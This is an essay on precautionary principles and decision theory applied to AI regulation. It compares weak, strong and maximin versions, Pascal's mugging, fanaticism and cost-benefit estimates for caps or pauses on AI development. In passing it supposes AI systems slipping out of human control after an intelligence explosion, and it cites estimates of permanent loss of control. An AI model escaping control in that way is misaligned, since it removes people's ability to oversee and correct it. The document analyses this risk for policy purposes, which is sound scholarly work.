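Regulators have often waited too long for proof that a product was harmful. By the time they accepted that asbestos caused lung disease, they could no longer prevent much of the damage. A precautionary principle is a rule for when governments should act on a serious threat without waiting for proof. Since the 1980s, countries have written such principles into treaties on ozone, biodiversity and climate change, and some legal scholars now apply them to AI. One version only bars governments from using lack of proof as an excuse for inaction, while another could halt an industry.

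### Three parts of a precautionary rule

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) divides any precautionary principle into a harm condition (how bad the threat must be), an evidence condition (how well supported the threat must be) and a recommended response. Changing any of the three produces a different principle.

The weak version comes from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but they may still decline to act for other reasons.

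The usual source of the strong version is SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up at a conference. It covers any threat to health or the environment, calls for precautionary measures and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It also calls on governments to examine all the alternatives, "including no action", so the many people who read it as a ban on anything not proved safe go beyond the text. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds that shifting the burden means proving safety to some chosen standard, not with certainty.

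Other versions apply only to catastrophes. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under four conditions adapted from John Rawls. These are that decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, that they care little about gains above the minimum maximin guarantees, that the options it rejects could lead to unacceptable outcomes, and that those outcomes are realistic.

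The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of the strong version, but he accepts a precautionary principle for catastrophes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which he later developed into a catastrophic harm principle. Under this approach, when people face a potential catastrophe and nobody can assign it a probability, regulators should allow a large margin of safety and achieve it in the least costly way.

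### The same evidence under each version

These versions of the principle lead to very different responses to METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic. Given that finding, the probability of the dangerous state is 4.4% on the earlier illustrative numbers, and minimising expected loss at that probability favours auditors.

The weak version permits any rung but does not require one. Officials could not reject a cap just because the acceleration might not last, but the cap would have to be cost-effective. A measure is cost-effective if it reaches a goal at the lowest cost, whether or not its benefits exceed that cost, so the choice of goal determines the rung. Auditors are the cheapest way to avert a fifth of the loss, the cap is the cheapest way to avert half, and only a pause averts four-fifths. The Rio Declaration does not specify how much of a danger governments should avert.

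Critics call the weak version trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty. Steel replies that the weak version rules out any decision method that stalls when the science is uncertain. The AI debate supports him. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that regulators should postpone rules aimed at AI's existential risks until they know more. The weak version rules out such a postponement if the reason for it is ignorance.

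Under the strong version, the developer has to show that its research is safe. If it can show this only for research at the present scale, the government should impose a cap. If it cannot show even that, the government should impose a pause.

The standard of proof determines how demanding this is. Suppose the developer can use the earlier test, with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. One negative result would lower the probability of danger from 4.4% to about 1%. If the law required a probability below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need five negative results from independent tests. Putting the burden on developers would at least give them a reason to investigate.

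If Gardiner's conditions hold, maximin selects the pause, as the worst-case calculation for robust control did. Sunstein's principle has no fixed result because he does not specify the margin of safety. If a margin means acting at a fraction of the usual threshold probability, the government could impose a cap at a probability of 4.4% by dividing the cap's threshold by 2.3. To impose a pause at the same probability, it would have to divide the pause's threshold by 12.

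| Version | Reporting and auditors | Cap on scale-up | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Permitted | Permitted if cost-effective | Permitted if cost-effective |
| Strong | Not enough without proof of safety | Required unless the developer shows that growth is safe | Required unless the developer shows that present research is safe |
| Gardiner's maximin | Rejected as too weak | Rejected as too weak | Required if all four conditions hold |
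| Sunstein's principle | Supported | Supported if the margin is at least 2.3 | Supported if the margin is at least 12 |

The table does not rank the versions by strength. *There is no core to precaution* argues that precautionary practices are too diverse for such a ranking and that no single rule can capture them. The AI case partly supports this, since either the strong version or Gardiner's could be stricter, depending on the standard of proof and on whether his conditions hold.

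### Do Gardiner's conditions hold?

Probabilities for an intelligence explosion are unreliable but not entirely missing. Ho and Whitfill's estimates bear on whether the feedback loop can sustain itself, and Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. None of this yields a dependable probability that a particular speed-up will end in disaster, so it is reasonable to say the condition holds today, although better measurement could change that.

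Officials may not need this condition. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a better basis for precaution is risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. For example, a government might weight the dangerous state by the square root of its probability. The threshold for the cap would fall from 10% to 1%, and the threshold for the pause from 53% to 28%. At a probability of 4.4%, this government would impose the cap but not the pause. It would be cautious while still taking probability into account, but it would have to defend its choice of weights.

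The condition about forgone gains is the hardest for a pause to satisfy. The total loss from a pause is 160 higher than from the cap if the danger is unreal, and only 140 lower if the danger is real. A government that chose the pause would therefore give up more in the safe state than it gained in the dangerous one, so it could hardly claim to care little about what it gave up. The cap comes much closer to satisfying the condition when compared with auditors, since its loss is 35 higher in the safe state and 315 lower in the dangerous one, though patients waiting for a treatment might still reject the comparison.

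Maximin also requires an option whose worst outcome is acceptable. On the illustrative ladder, a pause averts 85% of the loss. If this means that a pause makes the harm 85% smaller, its worst total is 350 and maximin selects it. If it means that a pause has an 85% chance of preventing extinction, its worst total is 1,200, because it could fail and leave the full loss plus the cost of the pause. Doing nothing has a worst total of 1,000, so maximin would then select doing nothing. Steel's version of Gardiner's conditions avoids this result by requiring that the precaution be certain to prevent the catastrophe, but no measure on the ladder meets that requirement.

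The last condition, realism, excludes far-fetched threats. During the 2024 debate on a Californian AI safety bill, an industry group called such dangers "speculative fiction". The philosopher David Resnik's tests of plausibility, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include whether a hypothesis is coherent and whether it has a precedent or analogy. An intelligence explosion has no precedent, but its mechanism is coherent, and METR has measured something that would be an early stage of it. That seems enough to call the explosion realistic. It is less clear that an explosion would be catastrophic, because that also depends on whether people could keep control of the resulting systems.

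Together, the conditions support the cap better than the pause. Steel doubts the approach more generally, because his version of the conditions also requires the precaution to cost very little, and almost any sensible rule would recommend such a precaution. The principle gives little help when a measure is costly or might fail, and both are true of a cap.

### Precaution against precaution

In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein calls the strongest forms of the precautionary principle incoherent because they forbid every option. He takes them to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. But regulation creates risks too. A pause in AI research could delay a cure or shift the research to less careful developers, so a government that followed the principle could neither allow the research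 nor stop it.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein is attacking a straw man, because most versions apply only to severe threats and the harms of regulating and not regulating are rarely equal. That reply works well for a toxic chemical with a safe substitute, but less well for AI, where people on both sides claim that the other side's policy could be disastrous.

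Steel finds several other replies inadequate. One is to require a minimum level of evidence for a threat, but this fails whenever the evidence for the precaution's side effects also reaches that level. Another, from Per Sandin, is to consider only the danger at hand, as a surgeon does when prescribing antibiotics to prevent an infection. Steel objects that a policy on antibiotics cannot reasonably ignore resistant bacteria. A third reply is that governments have a stronger duty not to cause harm than to prevent it. But imposing a regulation is itself an action, so this duty would count against the regulation.

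Steel's own answer is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. He gives the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as an example. If no version can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war, the principle cannot justify one. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

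To apply this, the government sets a safety target and then looks for the least demanding evidence condition that gives a consistent result. Suppose it starts with a rule that bans anything that might cause a catastrophe. Letting a company continue could lead to an intelligence explosion, but pausing it could let a rival overtake it and cause a catastrophe. The rule therefore bans both options, and the government has to discard it.

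It could then require measured signs that the dangerous process has begun. METR's finding might meet that standard for self-acceleration. If there were no comparable signs that a cap was giving a rival a dangerous lead, the rule could support the cap without also counting against it. The cap would also be the most efficient measure if the target were to avert half the loss. But if a rival were visibly catching up, the same rule might count against the cap, and officials would have to seek a joint limit or a less ambitious target.

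This answer avoids the contradiction, but it gives a lot of discretion to the people who write the rule, because they choose the safety target and decide what counts as a sign. Someone who wanted a pause could set a lower standard for evidence about AI research than for evidence about rivals. Officials can limit this bias by setting one evidence standard for both dangers before they look at the latest data.

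### Peterson's impossibility result

*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) offers a formal proof that no version of the principle can serve as a reasonable rule for choosing between actions that might be fatal. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) sets out the proof's premises. The precautionary premise is that, if two actions could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should prefer the other. This premise does not apply to negligible risks.

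Two further premises are standard in decision theory. People must be able to rank all their options consistently, and they must not prefer an action that is never better than another and sometimes worse. The last premise, which Peterson calls Archimedean, is that if a good outcome becomes less likely relative to a less good one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome can exactly make up for it.

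Two AI policies illustrate the conflict. Policy A makes early cures likely but carries a substantial risk of catastrophe. Policy B makes the cures likely to arrive late but reduces the risk just enough to compensate for the delay. The Archimedean premise implies that the two policies are equally good. But catastrophe is less likely under B, so if the difference is large enough to count, the precautionary premise implies that B is strictly better, which contradicts the first ranking.

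Boyer-Kassem rejects the Archimedean premise because it assumes that ordinary benefits can compensate for a risk of catastrophe, which many supporters of precaution deny. He also points out that the proof requires a full list of possible outcomes. Regulators had no such list when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to damage the ozone layer, and nobody has one for AI.

His other objection is that the precautionary premise compares only each option's most likely route to disaster. Suppose continued AI research has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in one way, while a pause could cause an equally bad one in five separate ways, each with a 4% chance. If these cannot happen together, the pause has a 20% chance of disaster. The premise still favours the pause, because 10% is much more than 4%, but no sensible supporter of precaution would agree.

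Peterson replied to Boyer-Kassem's objections, but Boyer-Kassem (2017) stood by them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. Stewart has since proved, in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, that impossibility results hold even with a much weaker Archimedean premise and without assuming that people can rank every option. Objecting to Peterson's particular assumptions is therefore not enough to rescue the principle. In any case, the illustrative ladder measures delayed benefits and catastrophic losses in the same units, so anyone who uses it has accepted trade-offs between them and cannot then add a rule that forbids those trade-offs.

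### When both sides claim a catastrophe

Winter and Bullock reject the strong form of the precautionary principle for AI because it would prohibit transformative systems for the foreseeable future. They consider the argument from catastrophic harm sound in theory but unclear in its implications. They argue that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research if democracies restricted AI, and that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

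Several versions of the precautionary principle cannot settle a dispute in which every option risks catastrophe. The weak version bars people from dismissing either danger because it is uncertain, but does not help them choose between the two. A rule that Peterson proposed in 2003 removes every option with any chance of a sufficiently bad outcome, which would leave the government with no options. Maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome, still works if one catastrophe is worse than the other. If both are extinction, every option has the same worst outcome, and the options differ only in their lesser downsides.

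The size of the added danger matters more than whether someone can imagine it. At a 30% probability of the dangerous state, moving from auditors to the cap lowers the expected total by 70. The cap would therefore be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of a rival causing a separate loss of 1,000 by more than seven percentage points. At a 12% probability, that limit falls to 0.7 points. Officials cannot estimate these figures precisely, but they could reasonably judge that a short, moderate cap would help a rival only a little and that a long pause by one country might help a rival much more.

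Reporting and auditors largely avoid the problem, apart from the risk of leaks to rivals, because neither stops research or gives a rival much time to catch up. Steel's approach can therefore support them even when it cannot consistently support a cap.

### A legal duty to regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues go further than most supporters of precaution by arguing that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They compare humanity's position with that of small island states in the 1991 climate talks. The representative of those states said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

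Some case law supports them. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take appropriate measures over the seabed activities they sponsor when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights relied on the principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess certain industrial risks and inform the public about them.

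The legal basis for extending the principle to AI is much weaker. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law, and at least one scholar thinks it applies only to the environment. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the river treaty at issue. Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden lacks sufficient international support, but favour doing so for AI because developers are best placed to understand their own products.

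Strong precautionary principles would keep AI products off the market until people fully understood the potential harms. No general-purpose model could meet that standard today. The rule would also take effect too late if self-acceleration began before a release.

McGinnis thinks the certain benefits of AI outweigh its speculative dangers. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, writing for an American technology think tank in 2019, warned that precaution based on exaggerated fears would slow innovation. These objections apply most strongly to a pause or a ban on release, and much less to the EU's version of the principle, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating. Winter and Bullock think this version could be compatible with their own strategy, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already invokes it.

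Precaution may also give governments a legal defence. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a country may base a health measure on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A government that restricted AI imports could make a similar argument if a trading partner complained, but it would still have to show that it had acted in good faith.

The duty to cooperate is the most relevant duty for the early rungs. In 2001 the sea tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear plant and devise ways to deal with them. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would favour governments sharing what they learn from reporting and audits, but it would not oblige any of them to impose a pause.

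## Small probabilities of enormous losses

On the illustrative ladder, a pause is the best rung when the probability of the dangerous state exceeds 533 divided by the loss *L*. That threshold is 53% when *L* is 1,000, 0.053% when *L* is a million and 0.00053% (about 1 in 190,000) when *L* is a hundred million. Unless officials are certain there is no danger, some claimed loss will be large enough to justify a pause.

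*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) cites a calculation in which Bostrom gives a 1% chance to a future containing 10^52 happy lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth far more than saving a billion people today. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that even a tiny chance of a good outweighs any certain good if the uncertain one is large enough, and likewise for losses.

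### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal values happy days in proportion to their number, without limit. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise, however generous. He also always chooses the option with the highest expected value.

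Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for it. Pascal puts the chance of receiving them at 1 in 10 quadrillion, which still gives the promise an expected value of 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. He could avoid the historical Pascal's wager about God by rejecting infinite values, but that doesn't help here because all the numbers are finite.

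Pascal's mistake is to settle on a probability before he hears how much the mugger will promise. An official would make the same mistake by accepting that any warning about AI, however extreme, has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. Anyone who wanted a pause would then only need to predict a loss of more than 533 billion.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. He defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* such that

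a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain

Wilkinson's arguments do not assume that people should maximise expected value. One argument starts with saving a single life for certain. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better, and so does each further exchange of an equally slight drop in probability for another enormous increase in lives. After about 14 million exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. But if every exchange is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, this last option is better than the first. To stop the sequence, a person has to say that at some point no number of extra lives could make up for a slightly lower chance of success. Wilkinson concedes that some people will find this easier to accept than fanaticism.

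He next assumes that multiplying every value in a choice by the same number should not change which option is better. Anyone who accepts this but rejects fanaticism must also accept that, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, no benefit at the lower probability, however large, is better than even the smallest benefit at the higher one.

Wilkinson's other arguments concern events that nobody can change. Suppose someone does not prefer a long-shot gamble to a safe benefit, but is unsure how much good or bad happened in ancient Egypt. If this uncertainty is spread widely enough, the gamble is at least as likely as the safe option to bring the world's total value up to any given level, and more likely for some levels. Even very cautious theories then favour the gamble, so the choice depends on beliefs about ancient Egypt, which neither option affects. The person may also know that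 learning the truth about the past would reverse the preference, whatever the truth was, but be unable to reverse it without doing the research.

Tarsney uses the same kind of background uncertainty to separate ordinary risks from Pascalian ones. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that this uncertainty supports taking many long-shot gambles with a probability of one in a billion or more, and probably some with a much lower probability.

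In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers ten times as many years in exchange for a 0.1% lower chance of receiving them, then repeats the offer. After 50,000 trades, the chance of living any longer is below 1 in 10^21. They prove that any theory must be reckless (their term for roughly what Wilkinson calls fanatical), be timid enough to refuse one of these apparently excellent trades, or deny that "better than" is transitive. They find serious problems with all three options.

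A reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward for certain. Given weak assumptions, they must also violate a basic principle about gambles by valuing some gambles above every prize those gambles could yield. They would then exchange any winnings from such a gamble for another ticket.

The same three options exist for losses, and Beckstead and Thomas consider timidity even less plausible there. A timid government could reject a policy for making a possible catastrophe slightly more likely, even if the policy also made the catastrophe a thousand times smaller.

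### Ways to avoid it

**Ignoring tiny probabilities.** Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived the idea. Smith argues that people cannot calculate probabilities exactly, so any rule must tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson replies that the cut-off would need the same tolerance. People could then ignore probabilities twice as large, then three times as large, until they were ignoring everything. (Smith himself prefers a cut-off that varies with the decision, which does not always rule out fanaticism.)

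Monton argues that people live only once and will not face enough low-probability gambles for their luck to average out. Wilkinson thinks this argument is weaker for moral decisions, because many people make them and the results average out across all of them.

A simple cut-off also depends on how finely officials describe a danger. If an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance and could happen in 200 equally likely ways, each way has a probability of 0.005%. A government that ignored everything below 0.01% would ignore all 200. It would also impose a cap to prevent a 0.0101% chance of losing a million, but do nothing about a 0.0099% chance of losing a billion. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the most extreme outcomes, up to a fixed combined probability, except to break ties. Splitting a danger into finer descriptions would then make no difference, but the response would still change abruptly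 at the cut-off.

People who support ignoring very small probabilities disagree about where to set the threshold. The naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 in 1777, while Monton's figure is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller.

**Limiting how bad an outcome can be.** If no loss on the ladder could count for more than a million, the threshold for a pause would never fall below 0.053%. But the government would then hardly distinguish between disasters near the limit, so it could approve a policy that cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.99% but made the disaster a thousand times worse. A limit on value would also still allow some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia so close to the upper limit that helping everyone adds almost nothing. Its citizens might do better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if a conspiracy theory about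 a terrible past is true, because total value would then be further from the limit and the help would add more.

**Doubting larger claims more.** Baumann points out in *Counting on numbers* (2009) that Bostrom's Pascal already finds a promise of 20,000 livres much less credible than one of 100. If credibility falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise does not help the mugger. In Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), Pascal adopts such a formula, and the mugger responds that exponentially many colleagues are making the same offer. Pascal can save his wallet with a steeper formula, but his only reason for choosing it is that he wants to keep the wallet.

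Hiller and Hasan's own solution is that for every strange story in which paying the mugger brings a vast reward, there is an equally credible one in which refusing does, so the two cancel out. Pascal should still back away from a mugger who might hit him, because there is no equally credible story in which backing away is just as dangerous.

Officials can use this to distinguish bare assertions from evidence. A bare assertion that AI research will destroy a vast future is no more credible than one that restricting research will, so the two cancel. METR's measurements of faster progress break that symmetry because they are evidence for a particular danger. But the assertions cancel only if their probabilities are almost exactly equal. If 10^52 lives are at stake, even a difference of one in a trillion is decisive.

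**Limiting the influence of outliers.** *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) examines how people should choose when they are unsure which ethical theory is right. It finds that averaging across theories, weighted by confidence in each, is vulnerable to fanaticism, as is maximin, but that using the median is not. Governments could likewise use the median of expert estimates. If nine advisers put the expected loss at 20 and one puts it at a billion, the average supports a pause, while the median supports only reporting. However, the median would also stay at 20 if four of the ten advisers had correctly identified a serious danger and the other six still estimated 20.

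### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in climate policy. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so they are unsure how wide the range of possible responses is. Weitzman showed that this can produce a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme warming falls only slowly as its severity increases. He also made the standard economic assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. Under these conditions, the expected benefit of securing one more unit of consumption for the future is infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

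Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate. A limit on the value of survival makes the answer finite, but it then depends on the limit and on the tail of the probability distribution, and nobody knows either with confidence. He thought other dangers, including runaway computer systems, might raise the same problem.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people are extremely averse to very low consumption. Together, these conditions imply that society should pay any amount to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, for instance from an asteroid, but no society behaves this way. He also argued that governments may learn about a disaster early enough to change course, though an intelligence explosion might leave little time for that.

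Which response on the ladder is right depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows, and nobody has the data to tell how quickly it falls for AI. Suppose there is a 6% chance of losing 1,000, a 0.6% chance of losing 10,000, and the probability keeps falling tenfold each time the loss grows tenfold. Each possibility then adds 60 to the expected loss. A government that considers only the first should use auditors, one that considers two should impose a cap, and one that considers nine should pause, although the ninth is a 1 in 1.7 billion chance of losing 100 billion. If the probability fell twentyfold at each step instead, the total would never exceed 120, and considering more extreme losses could never justify more than a cap.

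### How probable is an AI catastrophe?

These problems matter less if the probability of disaster is not tiny. Most published estimates cover AI in general rather than an intelligence explosion.

| Source of estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, same tournament | Same | 3% (median) |
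| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe loss of human power | 5% or 10% (median, depending on wording) |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | AI causes human extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | AI goes "really, really badly" | 25% |
| AI Futures Project, as used by Gan | Permanent loss of control if development runs at full speed | 75% |

The last figure is the closest to a probability of catastrophe given an explosion. About half of the researchers who answered the 2023 survey's question about the explosion itself saw at least a roughly even chance that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. Multiplying figures from different rows would be misleading, because the respondents were answering different questions. But an official who saw a 4.4% chance of an explosion,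 as in the earlier example, and a 5% chance that one would end in catastrophe would put the chance of both at 0.22%.

Governments already regulate much smaller risks. If the superforecasters' 0.38% were spread evenly over the period, each person's risk would be about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is half the level that British nuclear regulators consider unacceptable for a member of the public, and 50 times the level they consider broadly acceptable. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. In early 2025, astronomers issued a formal warning about an asteroid called 2024 YR4 when its chance of hitting Earth passed 1%, although it could have devastated only a city. The estimate peaked at 3.1% and fell almost to zero within a week.

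Even the lowest estimate in the table is 38 times Buffon's cut-off, so supporters of a cut-off cannot use his to dismiss the danger. But the estimates for AI are less reliable than those for asteroids. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and correct their estimate after a few more nights of observation, while the AI figures are personal judgments that differ by a factor of about 200.

A large risk could still raise a Pascalian problem if each response had only a tiny chance of making a difference. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) constructs a Pascal's mugging from realistic beliefs about how everyday actions might affect humanity's long-term future. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* answers this kind of worry by comparing work on such risks to voting, which people do not usually consider fanatical. According to a summary, Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the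 Value of the Far Future* argues that people can discount small probabilities and still have reason to care about the distant future.

The problem is less serious for a national government than for an individual. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.38%, and a pause would avert 30 percentage points more of that danger than a cap would, then choosing the pause has about a 1 in 900 chance of preventing a catastrophe that the cap would not. The chance might be far smaller for a small country with no leading AI companies.

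### Spending to protect people now alive

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) shows that large precautions can make sense even without considering future generations. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's average annual income of about $85,000. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP.

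In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 2% of its income.

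A fuller calculation by Jones gives larger figures. Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best response is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. In the published version, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios.

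With the same baseline assumptions, the model's formulas imply that no spending is worthwhile if the risk is below about 0.24%. The lives at stake have a high but finite value, so a one-in-a-billion risk does not justify any spending. Jones also finds that spending is not justified when the risk is low and the measures against it are ineffective. The effectiveness figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody has measured it.

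Jones assumes that development continues, so the result supports safety spending more directly than a pause. But the same value of life can provide a rough threshold for a pause. If everyone would otherwise die, averting an extra 30% of the loss is worth 54 years of consumption. If a pause cost a tenth of a year's consumption more than a cap, it would be worthwhile when the probability of extinction exceeded about 0.2%. For a one-year pause, delayed cures could raise this threshold to about 3% if AI would have prevented every death that year. The ladder's 53% threshold therefore suits a much smaller disaster or a much more expensive pause.

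These thresholds fall within the range of published estimates, so people can disagree about a pause without invoking trillions of future lives. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments should use this ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which supports spending much more to reduce catastrophic risks than governments do now. An argument based on the distant future would also support extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which goes too far for a democracy.

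In an earlier paper, Jones found that it could make sense to accept a high existential risk in exchange for faster growth from AI if AI also reduced mortality. *'The AI Dilemma'*, which summarizes and extends that paper, finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

### Disasters caused by restriction

If *L* is large enough, the ordinary costs of a pause hardly matter. The decision then depends on whether the pause lowers the total probability of disaster, including any disaster the pause itself might cause.

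Suppose the probability of the dangerous state is 0.1% and *L* is a hundred million. A pause averts 30% more of the danger than the cap does, which is equivalent to lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points. A pause would therefore be a mistake if it added more than about 0.03 points of risk elsewhere. Officials would have to distinguish an added risk of 0.02 points from one of 0.04, and no evidence about AI is that precise. Enormous stakes do not automatically favour a pause, and they can make the right choice harder to identify.

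### Many warnings at once

A government may also hear from scientists worried about engineered viruses, nuclear war or a technology nobody has built yet. Suppose it receives 100 unrelated warnings, each with a 0.1% chance of a loss of 600,000, and each danger has its own ladder with the usual costs and effects. Each expected loss is 600, so a pause would be the best response to any one warning. Pausing all 100 activities would cost 20,000, but ignoring all the warnings would leave a 9.5% chance that at least one was real.

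If the government can spend only 1,000, it could pause five activities and avert an expected loss of 2,550. It could instead put auditors on all 100 activities for 500 and use most of the rest to impose caps on 14 of them, averting an expected loss of 14,940, nearly six times as much. With a limited budget, the government should compare how much expected loss each extra unit of spending averts, rather than respond to each warning as if it were the only one.

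Better evidence of one danger would still justify concentrating on it. If the probability for AI were 5% instead of 0.1%, moving from a cap to a pause on AI would avert about 56 units of expected loss per unit spent, while auditors for each of the other dangers would avert 24. The government should then pay for the AI pause first, even though the possible loss is the same for every danger.
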